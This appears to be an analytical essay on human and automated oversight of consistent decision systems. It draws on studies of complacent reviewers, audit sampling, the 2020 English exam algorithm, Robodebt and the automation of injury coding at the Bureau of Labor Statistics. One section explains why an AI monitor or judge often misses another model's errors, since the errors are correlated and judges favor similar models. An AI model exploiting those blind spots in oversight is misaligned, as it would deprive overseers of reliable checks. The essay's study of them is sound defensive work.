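*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *d* the chance that the check catches the error, *H* the harm this avoids and *c* the cost of the check. A more reliable system has a lower *p*, so fewer checks are worthwhile. (A reviewer who sometimes changes correct outputs does harm as well, which makes checking less attractive still.)

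Dell'Acqua's mathematical model uses a simple version of this condition, in which a recruiter who makes the effort always finds the right answer. It shows that better AI can lead to more mistakes overall even if everyone behaves rationally. For example, if a check costs a tenth as much as a wrong decision and the AI is right 80% of the time, the recruiter should check everything, and every decision will be correct. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the recruiter should check nothing, and 5% of decisions will be wrong. Checking every decision would prevent these mistakes, but it would cost twice as much as the mistakes do.

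This is difficult because the recruiter has to know how often the AI is wrong. For example, a clerk in a pension office looks over the amounts that a program has calculated. A quick look costs $2 of the clerk's time, and a wrong pension costs the pensioner $1,000 on average. The clerk found six errors in the last 1,000 cases, so *p* × *d* = 0.006, and each look is worth $6, well above the $2 it costs.

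The clerk could also recalculate each pension from the original documents, which would cost $20 and catch 90% of errors. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many errors the quick look misses:

| Per 1,000 pensions | Quick look catches 90% of errors | Quick look catches 10% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong pensions | About 7 | 60 |
| Errors the clerk finds | 6 | 6 |
| Errors the clerk misses | About 1 | 54 |
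| Value of each full recalculation | $6 | $54 |

The full recalculation is a waste of money in the first situation and well worth its cost in the second, but the clerk finds six errors in both. From daily experience, the clerk can learn what a check costs and how many errors it finds, but not the chance of error, because the clerk never sees the errors that got through. To learn that, someone needs an independent reference, such as a full recalculation of a few hundred pensions.

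If the supplier then improves the program and the quick look finds only one error in 1,000 cases, each look is worth $1 and costs $2, so the clerk sensibly stops checking. But the clerk also stops learning anything about the program. If it gets worse next year, checking will be worthwhile again, and the clerk will have no way of knowing.

The calculation also undervalues checks on a consistent system. If the program underpays everyone who once held two part-time jobs, finding one such case could lead the office to correct 200 pensions. Finding it is then worth $200,000 instead of $1,000, provided the clerk reports it and somebody looks for the cause. The clerk may also give the harm too little weight, since the clerk does the checking but the pensioner loses the money.

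People seem to make a rough version of this calculation. Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who described checking less when the stakes were low, time was short or the AI had been doing well. One programmer in the main experiment said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't deserve more effort, so laboratory studies may understate how much people check when an error would do real harm.

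Still, people's sensible wish to save effort doesn't explain everything. Somebody who knowingly skips a check should be less sure of the result, but the programmers who missed hidden defects were usually confident. The flight simulator results are even harder to explain this way. People whose steady system missed seven malfunctions in each block had much more reason to watch it than people whose system missed two, yet they were no better at catching its failures. The steady group as a whole didn't steer significantly better than the alternating group, so it doesn't seem to have gained anything from paying less attention to the gauges.

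### Does the reason for adoption matter?

These experiments vary a system's reliability, its steadiness or the correctness of its advice, but not an organization's reason for adopting it. They support the claim that people tend to check a system less when it seems to work well, but that would be equally true of a reliable system bought to save money. The findings on complacency support the argument about motive only if systems bought for consistency behave more steadily than others, or if the motive itself changes how closely people check.

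Field data can't settle this yet. No survey seems to report both how much AI output organizations review and why they adopted the AI. The U.S. Census Bureau asked about motives in its business survey, but its published results on AI adoption don't include human review. Yu and colleagues' data cover reviews that took place, so they can't show what share of agents' work went unreviewed, and they don't record why a project used agents.

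The little evidence on workload is anecdotal and comes from organizations that want savings. Tate and Yang's *'Like drinking from a firehose'* describes a 2026 panel discussion with people from industry in New Zealand. Reviewers used to do about 20% of the work on a document and now do more than 80%, because a colleague can generate a 50-page report in under half an hour. Sometimes they can't keep up and "let it go". A senior manager at a multinational wanted to cut an engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. One panel is thin evidence, but a company that automates to save money may review too little because it has no one left to do the work. A company that automates for consistency and keeps its staff might well review more.

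The closest thing to evidence about motive is an accident in the design of Dell'Acqua's experiment. Collins notes that the instructions for the two imperfect AIs differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. Recruiters with the better AI read that it had been performing "very well" and had made "a few mistakes", while those with the worse AI read "well" and "some mistakes". Collins suspects that the numbers had no effect but that the wording may have had one. If so, how an organization describes a system could change how closely people check it, even before anyone has seen how well it works. An organization that buys a system to improve its decisions will probably tell its staff that the system makes good decisions.

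Nobody appears to have tested whether an organization's reason for adopting AI affects how closely people check it, and more basic questions are also open. Gaube and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the conditions for effective human oversight of AI were not yet understood. A first test of the motive would take few resources. Researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same outputs with the same errors, tell one group that the organization bought the system to cut costs and the other that it bought the system to make decisions more consistent, and count how many errors each group catches.

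## Which errors of a consistent system go unnoticed

Even an attentive reviewer needs a reason to suspect that a decision is wrong. Usually the reason is that two people judged the same case differently, later events contradicted the decision, the person affected complained, or the result looked strange to someone who knows the case. A consistent system removes the first of these signals and changes the others in less obvious ways.

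Consistency has the least effect on whether people notice errors that show up in outcomes. If a bank lends to people who can't repay, they default whether a program or a loan officer approved them. Consistency may even make such errors easier to notice, because applying one fixed rule to 10,000 borrowers gives the bank a clearer record of how the rule performs than it would get from 50 loan officers who each use their own. But many decisions never produce an outcome that would reveal an error. If the bank wrongly turns down an applicant, it doesn't find out that the applicant would have repaid the loan.

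Complaints often start with a comparison. A tenant who can't get a heating grant has a strong case if a neighbor in the same position got $500. If the program refuses both, neither can make that argument, and both may reasonably conclude that tenants don't qualify.

Surprise depends on what people are used to. Tammy Dobbs noticed at once when Arkansas cut her home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Someone who joined the program a year later and got 32 hours from the start would have had no earlier allotment to compare that with.

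### What disagreement reveals

Suppose two caseworkers decide the same 10,000 applications, yes or no, and each is wrong about 5% of them. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that exactly one of them is wrong about an application is

0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%

Suppose two reviewers independently decide whether to approve the same 10,000 applications to a city, and each is wrong about 5% of them. They will disagree on about 950 applications, which the city can look at again, and they will both be wrong about only 25. A perfectly repeatable program with the same error rate makes 500 mistakes, but running it twice produces no disagreements, and would produce none even if it were wrong about half of the applications.

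Disagreement also gives a minimum error rate, even if nobody knows the right answers. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so caseworkers who disagree on 9.5% of applications must have an average error rate of at least 4.75%. The program always gives the same application the same answer, so the same reasoning gives a minimum of zero, which doesn't help estimate how often the program is wrong.

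Real people's mistakes aren't independent, so disagreement reveals fewer of them than this. Suppose nine in ten applications are easy, and each of two caseworkers is wrong about 1% of the easy ones and 41% of the hard ones. Each is still wrong 5% of the time overall. But because they find the same applications hard, they are both wrong about 1.7% of all applications instead of 0.25%, even without copying each other, and they disagree on 6.6%.

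*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 computer programs that people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults were independent. A city that replaces two caseworkers with one program therefore loses a useful signal, though a weaker one than the 9.5% suggests.

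### What an audit reveals

The program's mistakes are easy to count if the city has an independent reference. Suppose it draws 200 applications at random and has experienced staff decide them from the original documents, without seeing the program's answers. If the staff are always right, these are the chances that the audit will include at least one mistake:

| Share of applications the program gets wrong | Mistakes per 100,000 applications | Chance that 200 include a mistake |
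|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 99.996% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 87% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 18% |

The audit will almost certainly reveal a 5% error rate, but it will probably miss a fault that affects one application in a thousand. The chance of finding two or more such applications is less than 2%, and auditors who find only one may take it for an isolated slip.

The audit would have had the same 18% chance of including a mistake if caseworkers had made the same 100 mistakes at random, so consistency doesn't explain the low chance. Errors go unnoticed because many organizations have no independent reference and some faults affect very few people. Consistency matters because it removes an easy substitute for the reference, which is comparing two people's answers.

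### Four kinds of quiet failure

A small audit is more likely to miss a wrong rule for a rare group than any other error. Arkansas's mistake in coding cerebral palsy affected hundreds of people in a program of thousands. Errors in a group this small barely change overall accuracy, yet people in the group may have no chance of a correct decision, whereas a careless clerk would have got some of their cases right.

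A good rule can become a bad one when circumstances change. Suppose the city set its heating grants when gas and heating oil cost about the same, and then the price of oil doubles. Households with oil heating can now buy half as much fuel with their grants, even though nobody has changed the system. It will still pass every test that compares its new answers with its old ones. A caseworker who heated with oil would probably have noticed the price increase. Australia's jobseeker system failed in much this way after Parliament changed the law.

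An omission outside the assigned task is harder to see, because everything the system does report may be correct. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) built 64 short radiology cases that each combined a lung nodule with a more urgent danger, such as air trapped in the chest under pressure. When told to report everything significant, four language models mentioned the danger almost every time. When told to give a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned it in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

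Newer models may do better, and the gap ranged from minimal to complete across all seven models in the study. People have the same weakness. In an earlier experiment that Shin describes, 83% of radiologists searching scans for nodules failed to report a matchbook-sized picture of a gorilla that researchers had added. But a hospital that scores an AI only on nodules could give it the highest score even if it omits a finding that kills the patient. In a test of 24 cases, a second AI restored every omitted finding when given a broader, open-ended instruction.

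A system can also measure the wrong thing consistently. The hiring company pymetrics had job applicants play online games that measured traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, it trained a model to tell at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, 2026). The score therefore measures how much an applicant plays like the people who already work there. That is a sensible target if those people are good at the job and nobody who plays differently would be. Otherwise the model will reliably turn away promising applicants, and the employer won't find out, because it never sees them work. Bommasani and colleagues didn't test how well the games predict performance, so how often this happened is unknown.

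The researchers found a problem that overall averages had hidden. U.S. regulators may investigate when one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across about 4.2 million applications from 2018 to 2022, the models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 80% threshold. But when the researchers looked at each job separately, 10.6% of the positions they could test failed the standard for Black applicants. About 26% of Black applicants' applications went to these positions.

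### One algorithm for many employers

The pymetrics data cover 156 employers, so a fault in its method could lead one employer after another to reject the same applicant. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who co-led the study, and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman had earlier argued that this is the real moral problem with arbitrary algorithms. In their view, an employer who rejects someone for a pointless reason, or for no reason, doesn't necessarily wrong that person, because employers have no general duty to pursue their own aims efficiently. Rejecting someone because of race is wrong, but for other reasons. Managers' quirks differ, so an applicant rejected because of one manager's quirk can try another manager.

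When one algorithm replaces those managers, its quirks shut out the same people everywhere. Creel and Hellman think that exclusion on this scale needs a justification. An arbitrary rule has no justification, and even a rule that suits the employer may not have a good enough one. Passing a standard test of fairness between groups doesn't solve the problem, because the algorithm can still misjudge the same individuals every time. Creel and Hellman therefore recommend making decisions less uniform, for example by adding randomness.

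Bommasani and colleagues found part of the pattern this argument predicts. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. To bring that share below 0.1%, people would have to apply to 25 positions, whereas ten would be enough with independent decisions.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a shared algorithm needn't leave more people without work. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will miss out whether the firms use one ranking or 90. With a shared ranking, the first firm hires the top candidate, the next firm hires the runner-up, and so on. This is a good objection to the claim that uniformity reduces the number of people who find jobs, but Hedden and Raghavan consider algorithms that rank everyone and do all the hiring, while pymetrics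 only screened applicants. A shared screen could prevent more people from being considered by a human recruiter without changing how many get hired.

Several algorithms together contain more information than one equally good algorithm. Variety also helps people find mistakes. If ten employers judge an applicant differently, one of them may hire the person and learn that the other nine were wrong. If all ten reject the applicant because they rely on the same score, none of them will see how the person would have performed.

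Buying from different suppliers may not restore much variety. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of the same applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable and rightly rejected, but models also tend to agree when they are wrong.

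### Checking one AI with another

An organization that can't afford to have people check every decision may use a second AI instead. The value of this check depends on how often the two make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the arithmetic. If two models are wrong with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

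*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Two models with error rates of 10% and 5% will both be wrong in 0.5% of cases if their errors are independent. The overlap can be as high as 5%, in which case comparing the two models reveals none of the better one's mistakes. The next table shows the results for two models that each get about 5% of 10,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong.

| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Models disagree | Share of the first model's mistakes that the second exposes |
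|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 950 | 95% |
| 0.4 | 215 | 570 | 57% |
| 1 | 500 | 0 | 0% |

A correlation of 0.4 is realistic. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine leading models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

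9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item in a thousand. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The figure for human annotators on the same test was 5.8 votes, so people also share mistakes, but fewer. (Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and some of the items are open to debate, so a few of these shared errors may be defensible readings.)

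Other tasks give similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that when two models on one large leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three models and found an average error correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters.

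Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that errors grew more alike as models became more capable. Most of these tests used older models, so results for current models may differ.

AI judges also favor models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others, and models more similar to a judge tended to get higher marks from it (average correlation 0.84). The correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy, which could raise both a model's marks and its similarity to a good judge. For example, one Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the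 Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Part of the reason is that a judge will mark a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same answer itself.

Choosing a judge from a different model family helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from a set of 15 open models, reading each model's judgment from its internal activity. The error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%), and with another way of reading the models it was slightly higher. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as whether the two came from the same family.

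Gorbett and colleagues also tried to catch errors by looking for contradictions. If a model accepts both the claim that 61 is less than 72 and the claim that it is more, an auditor can tell that one answer is wrong without knowing any arithmetic. This test can't catch a model that accepts only the false claim, because that model doesn't contradict itself. When the researchers trained their readings on both halves of such pairs, which encourages consistent answers, contradictions exposed only 5 to 39% of shared errors on three of the test sets. This directly supports the premise that a consistent system's errors don't show up as disagreement.

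A second AI can still be worth having, since in the middle row of the table it exposes more than half of the first one's mistakes. But when the two AIs agree, the organization learns much less than it would if an independent reference agreed with the first.

### England's 2020 exam grades

The conclusion that consistent errors last longer is harder to test, because nobody has a list of faults showing when each began and when people noticed it. Two public failures at least show that the delay can vary greatly.

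In March 2020, the UK government canceled the summer's school exams because of the coronavirus pandemic, and England's exam regulator, Ofqual, had to oversee grading without them. Teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Their grades were generous. At A level, the exams that decide most university places, they would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7% to 13.9%. In its interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), Ofqual said that the "key purpose" of adjusting the grades was fairness between students, since some schools would have been more generous than others. It wanted a grade to represent the same standard at every school, so its motive was consistency in the strict sense.

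The model predicted each school's results in each subject. For each grade, the predicted percentage of students who would get that grade or better was

*P* = *c* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

Here *c* is the percentage in the school's past results, *q* and *p* are the percentages expected from the earlier exam results of this year's and previous years' students respectively, and *r* is the share of students whose earlier results were on record. The interim report gives the example of a school with 35 students, where 6.7% of previous students had got an A*. This year's students had slightly better earlier results, so the prediction was 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2) = 7.9%, or about three students. The teachers' top three therefore got an A*, the next five got an A, and so on down to the last student, who failed. A final step adjusted the grade boundaries nationally. Examiners normally look at students' work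 at this stage, but this time there was none.

A brilliant student at a school with poor past results could easily get too low a grade under this system. Ofqual later tried to identify such students in *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020*. Ofqual also gave more weight to teachers' generous grades in small classes, because past results are a poor guide when a class has only a few students. This was statistically reasonable, but it meant that a model built to apply one standard favored students in small classes.

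Students got their A-level results on 13 August. The algorithm had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, nearly always by one grade, and raised just over 2%, according to Research Professional News. Students and school leaders were furious. Four days later, *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* announced that students would get the grades their teachers had submitted. Ofqual later apologized to a parliamentary committee.

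Ofqual had tested the model on 2019 results. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, its predictions were within one grade for more than 90% of students. But a student can lose a university place over one grade. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) found that regulators across the UK had mostly checked totals and done little human review of individual grades before results day, expecting appeals to deal with any problems. The Office thought the regulators could have predicted the concern about students whose grades were far below their teachers' predictions.

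People saw within hours that the algorithm's grades differed from what students had expected, but nobody could measure how many were wrong because there were no exam results to compare them with. Ofqual wrote of students who believed they would have done better, "We will never know." The protests therefore didn't show that the algorithm was less accurate than the teachers.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was a savings measure that the Australian government announced in its 2015 budget, expecting to recover well over a billion dollars in supposed welfare overpayments. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

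Suppose a student earned $13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits in the second half. Averaged over the year, that income comes to $500 a fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden $500 a fortnight from the welfare agency while on benefits. The calculation treated everyone alike, but it was unreliable for anyone whose income varied, and many people on benefits have irregular work. The agency then expected people to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years before.

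The scheme ran until November 2019, when the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded in a court case that a debt based on it was invalid. In 2020 the government announced refunds of about $721 million to some 373,000 people.

People had noticed the problem much earlier. By January 2017, recipients were publicizing false debts, and that April the Commonwealth Ombudsman published a report on the scheme. In the same year, some members of the tribunal that heard appeals rejected debts based on averaging. The government didn't challenge those rulings, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other recipients couldn't learn from them. A royal commission later found that government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that averaging alone lacked a proper legal basis.

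### Motive or the ability to compare?

The students had advantages over Robodebt recipients that had nothing to do with why either system was built, so the two cases don't show that failures come to light faster in a system built for consistency than in one built for savings. The students all got their results on the same morning and could compare them with their teachers' expectations. They could see from the 39.1% figure that the problem was widespread, and those who had lost a university place needed to act within days. A Robodebt letter reached one person at a time and concerned income from years earlier. Recipients couldn't easily tell whether the agency had made a mistake in their own case or in thousands.

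Suppose instead that Ofqual's model had worked well for everyone except students who had changed schools that year. Each of those students would have seen one disappointing grade, and the national figures would have looked normal. The students might have appealed one at a time for months before anyone saw the pattern, even though Ofqual's motive would have been the same. How quickly people see a failure therefore seems to depend more on whether they can compare results than on why the organization adopted the system.

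Motive may explain more about what happens after an error is noticed. Withdrawing the exam grades cost the government little money, while ending Robodebt meant giving up expected revenue and paying refunds. But Ofqual also gave up the comparability it had built the model to provide, and it did so in four days. The two cases differ in motive, visibility and the political influence of the people affected, so we can't tell from them how much each contributed. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also replaced their calculated grades after a public outcry, and their students could compare results just as easily, so their exam models don't help separate these causes.

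Consistent errors therefore do not necessarily last longer. They seem most likely to do so when they affect a small or scattered group of people who have no other result to compare with their own. An error that changes many people's results on the same day may be noticed sooner than the scattered mistakes of human judges.

### Repairing a systematic error

A systematic error is also easier to trace and repair. Once somebody finds the faulty rule behind the errors, the organization can correct every case it affected. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when outcomes depend on one algorithm's ranking than when they result from many algorithms together.

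In the pymetrics study, the models always give the same score to the same game data, so Bommasani and colleagues could calculate how each applicant would have done in every position. They found that every applicant would have received at least one recommendation. Hiring managers for 1,746 positions could not judge more than three million people again, and they might give different answers if they did.

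Ofqual could replace all its calculated grades in a single decision, and the Australian government could identify hundreds of thousands of people to refund because the same method had produced their debts. Correction was quick in England and slow in Australia, but in both countries it could include people who had never complained.

Suppose a program that replaced caseworkers wrongly refuses 100 people a year, all for the same reason, and the city takes five years to find out. It can then search its records for all 500 and pay them. If caseworkers had instead made 100 unrelated mistakes a year, and complaints had corrected only 20 of them each year, 400 people would still be unpaid after five years, and no single discovery would help them all. The program repeated its error for five years but left fewer people unpaid in the end. That advantage disappears if the city never finds the fault,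 hasn't kept the applications, or pays only the people who complained, as some Arkansas officials suggested doing.

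## Forms of oversight that suit a consistent system

A city can repair a systematic error only after somebody finds it, and reading decisions one at a time is often a poor way to find one. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, gives an example in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A European drug company had built an AI tool to rate the seriousness of incidents in which a factory departed from its procedures. Quality staff approved every rating, and each one looked reasonable. When Bhandari and the company compared several months of ratings by site, they saw that the tool had never rated one site's incidents above medium. The tool had learned from a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. It looked for words such as "sterile" and gave a low or medium rating when it didn't find them. Some of those incidents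 should have been rated high risk.

The staff who approved the ratings saw one incident at a time, and a medium rating for a packaging problem is plausible, so they weren't necessarily careless. Comparing ratings by site took little work, since the company already had them. But the comparison could only give grounds for suspicion, because packaging incidents might really be less serious, and somebody had to look at the incidents again to find out.

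### How many cases to check

A sample audit systematically reviews a sample of the system's decisions, and it can find errors that nobody has complained about. Its cost depends mostly on how rare a fault the organization wants to find.

If a fault affects a share *p* of all cases, a random case is free of it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* random cases are all free of it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one error, that last probability has to be 5%, which gives

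*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

The last column below uses the $20 that the pension office paid for a full recalculation.

| Share of cases with the fault | Cases to check | Cost at $20 a case |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $580 |
| 1% | 299 | $5,980 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $59,900 |

When *p* is small, *n* is close to 3/*p*. Conversely, an office that checks 300 random cases and finds no errors can be fairly confident that its error rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero.

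The formula assumes that reviewers recognize every error they see. If they recognize only half, the office has to check 5,990 cases for a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects one in a thousand. The formula also gives the number of cases needed to find just one error. A 95% chance of finding at least two takes about 4,700 cases, even if reviewers recognize every error.

Auditing a particular group can require far fewer applications than a random audit. Say that one household in 100 heats with oil and the city's program gets 10% of their grants wrong. The fault affects 0.1% of all applications, so a random audit needs 2,995 applications to have a 95% chance of including at least one wrong grant, while an audit of oil users alone needs 29. Either sample will contain about three wrong grants on average, but the problem is obvious in the smaller one, whereas three errors among 2,995 households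 may look like bad luck.

The drawback is that the city has to think of checking oil users in the first place. If it doesn't know where to look and checks 29 cases from each of 103 groups, it does as much work as in the random audit. Finding no errors in 29 cases also rules out only a high error rate, since a group with a 1% error rate would pass three times out of four. The best groups to check are probably those with complicated rules, little past data or a recent change in circumstances. The drug company's packaging site would have qualified because it was new to the tool.

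A city that can make 500 checks a year might use 290 on ten such groups and 210 on a random sample. The random sample would have a 95% chance of including an error if the program got at least 1.4% of cases wrong. To estimate the overall error rate, the city would have to weight each group by its share of all cases, or the extra checks on oil users would make the estimate too high.

### Blind second judgments and planted errors

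An audit needs somebody who knows the right answer, and experts are expensive. A cheaper method is to have an ordinary caseworker decide some cases without seeing the program's result. This prevents the caseworker from simply agreeing with the program, but the caseworker will also make mistakes. If the program gets 1% of yes-or-no cases wrong and the caseworker independently gets 10% wrong, they will disagree on 108 of 1,000 cases, and the program will be at fault in only nine of them. A third person has to settle the disagreements, and the audit will still miss the one case that both got wrong.

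Blind judgments are therefore an inefficient way to find isolated errors by a good program. They are better at finding faults that affect one kind of case. If caseworkers disagree with the program about 11% of applicants in general but 40% of those with oil heating, the city should review the oil-heating cases, even if it can't yet tell whether the caseworkers or the program is right. Blind judgments won't reveal mistaken assumptions that the caseworkers share with the program, however many cases they judge.

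Planted errors test the reviewers instead of the program. An organization slips some wrong results into the reviewers' normal work, counts how many they catch, and removes the rest before they take effect. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage.

The pension clerk found six real errors in 1,000 pensions but couldn't know how many others there were. Planting known errors lets the office estimate that number. If the office plants 40 errors and the clerk catches 12, the clerk's catch rate is about 30%, so there were probably about 20 real errors, of which the clerk missed 14. This estimate is rough because, with only 40 planted errors, chance in the catch rate alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 13 to 33. The estimate also depends on the planted errors being as hard to spot as real ones, which is difficult to arrange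 for a type of error that nobody has discovered yet. If the planted errors are easier to spot, the office will overestimate the clerk's catch rate and underestimate the number of real errors.

Staff may resent being tested, though planted errors could also keep them alert by making errors less rare. The office can also test the program directly by keeping a file of invented applicants, working out their correct results by hand, and running them through the program after every change. Arkansas could have found its cerebral palsy mistake with one such applicant, provided that somebody calculated the hours from the formula instead of copying the software's answer. This test costs very little, but it covers only situations that somebody thought to invent.

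### Overrides and appeals

Overrides can help to find a systematic error if reviewers record their reasons. A form could offer three: a fact in the file is wrong, the program ignores something relevant, or the reviewer would weigh the facts differently. A cautious organization could allow overrides for the first two reasons, which add information, and record the third without changing the decision.

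Somebody then has to count the reasons by type of case, as in the Arkansas example, where 160 objections about one diagnosis stood out against an expected 40. This adds little work if reviewers already see every case. But the log won't include errors that look normal, like those at the packaging site, or objections that staff don't bother to make. Australia's plan to correct home-care assessors who used the override button outside the permitted cases could easily have discouraged assessors from objecting. If overrides fall, the program may have improved or the reviewers may have given up, and planting errors is a good way to tell which.

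Appeals draw on a person who knows the case well and cares about the result. If a fault harms 100 people and each has an independent 5% chance of appealing, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

The organization will therefore almost certainly receive an appeal caused by the fault. But an appeal can expose a systematic error only if the person deciding it may question the rule as well as the facts, which Arkansas didn't allow. Someone must then look for other people in the same position, including those who never appealed.

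People also need to know enough to appeal. A usable notice lists the facts the program used, explains how they led to the result, and gives any previous result. Appeals are expensive for each case they correct, and the people who were harmed bear much of the cost. They are a poor substitute for an audit, but they can reveal problems that the auditors didn't know to look for.

### Injury coding at the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics

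The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics used several of these methods when it automated its injury statistics. Every year employers send it hundreds of thousands of short descriptions of workplace injuries, such as one about a nurse who strained her lower back while catching a patient. The bureau turns each description into six codes: occupation, nature of the injury, part of the body, event, source and, where there is one, secondary source. Staff choose from about 800 occupation codes and 1,400 source codes.

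People did all of this coding until the 2014 survey. The first round took about 25,000 hours a year, according to Measure's *Automated Coding of Worker Injury Narratives*, and finding and correcting errors took many more. Simple rules wouldn't have worked well, because the 10,325 cases involving janitors and cleaners in 2011 had more than 2,000 different job titles, and over 80% of the cases had titles with neither "janitor" nor "cleaner" in them.

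Alexander Measure, who works at the bureau, trained several statistical models on about 260,000 coded cases. To compare them with people, the bureau gave each of 1,000 other cases to three trained coders and hid the existing codes. The coders matched the original occupation code 64.4% of the time, while one of the best models, a logistic regression, matched it 77.5% of the time. For the event that caused the injury, the figures were 47.6% and 49.2%.

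This test wasn't entirely fair, because the models had learned from codes produced by the same process as the "right" answers, so a model that copied a common mistake would have got credit for it. The bureau later used a better reference, as Measure (2017) reports in *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding*. Three experts in different regions coded each of 1,000 cases without seeing the old codes or talking to each other, and experts at the national office settled their disagreements. Measure then scored a new neural network and the bureau's ordinary manual process, including its checks and reviews, against the resulting codes. The last column of the table comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025).

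| Code | Manual process correct | Neural network correct | Assigned by machine in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 78.6% | 90% |
| Nature of injury | 80.4% | 91.1% | 94% |
| Part of body | 84.4% | 91.9% | 91% |
| Event | 52.4% | 69.8% | 73% |
| Source | 62.8% | 75.8% | 71% |
| Secondary source | 79.4% | 85.0% | 91% |

The network made 39% fewer errors on average than the manual process. This is strong evidence that automation improved the statistics, because the comparison used experts' blind judgments and tested the manual process as it really worked. The test cases dated from 2011, however, so the result can't show how well a later model handles new kinds of injury.

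A random sample also gives much less information about rare injuries. Measure calculated a second score that gives every code equal weight, however seldom it occurs. For nature of injury, the network scored 54.0 out of 100 on this measure, compared with 91.1% for ordinary accuracy. The manual process scored lower still, at 38.2. A code that applies to one injury in a thousand will appear about once in a random sample of 1,000, which is too few to judge how well anyone assigns it. To check a rare code, the bureau would need a separate sample of cases likely to belong to it.

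### Sending doubtful and new cases to people

The Bureau of Labor Statistics can choose how much coding to leave to the model. For each description, the model estimates the probability of every possible code. If the highest probability exceeds a cutoff, the bureau accepts that code. Otherwise, a person decides. The bureau's *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data* explains that the model assigned only 26% of occupation codes in 2014 and no codes of other types. By 2019 it was assigning about 85% of all codes.

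A confidence cutoff puts people's time where errors are most common, but it misses the model's confident mistakes. For example, a model might be confident about 9,000 of 10,000 cases and wrong about 2% of those, while it would be wrong about 30% of the other 1,000. If people handled the doubtful cases perfectly, they would prevent 300 errors, but 180 would remain in the cases nobody reviews. A random sample of 149 confident cases would have a 95% chance of including at least one error. Without such a sample, the organization would learn almost nothing about the errors that remain.

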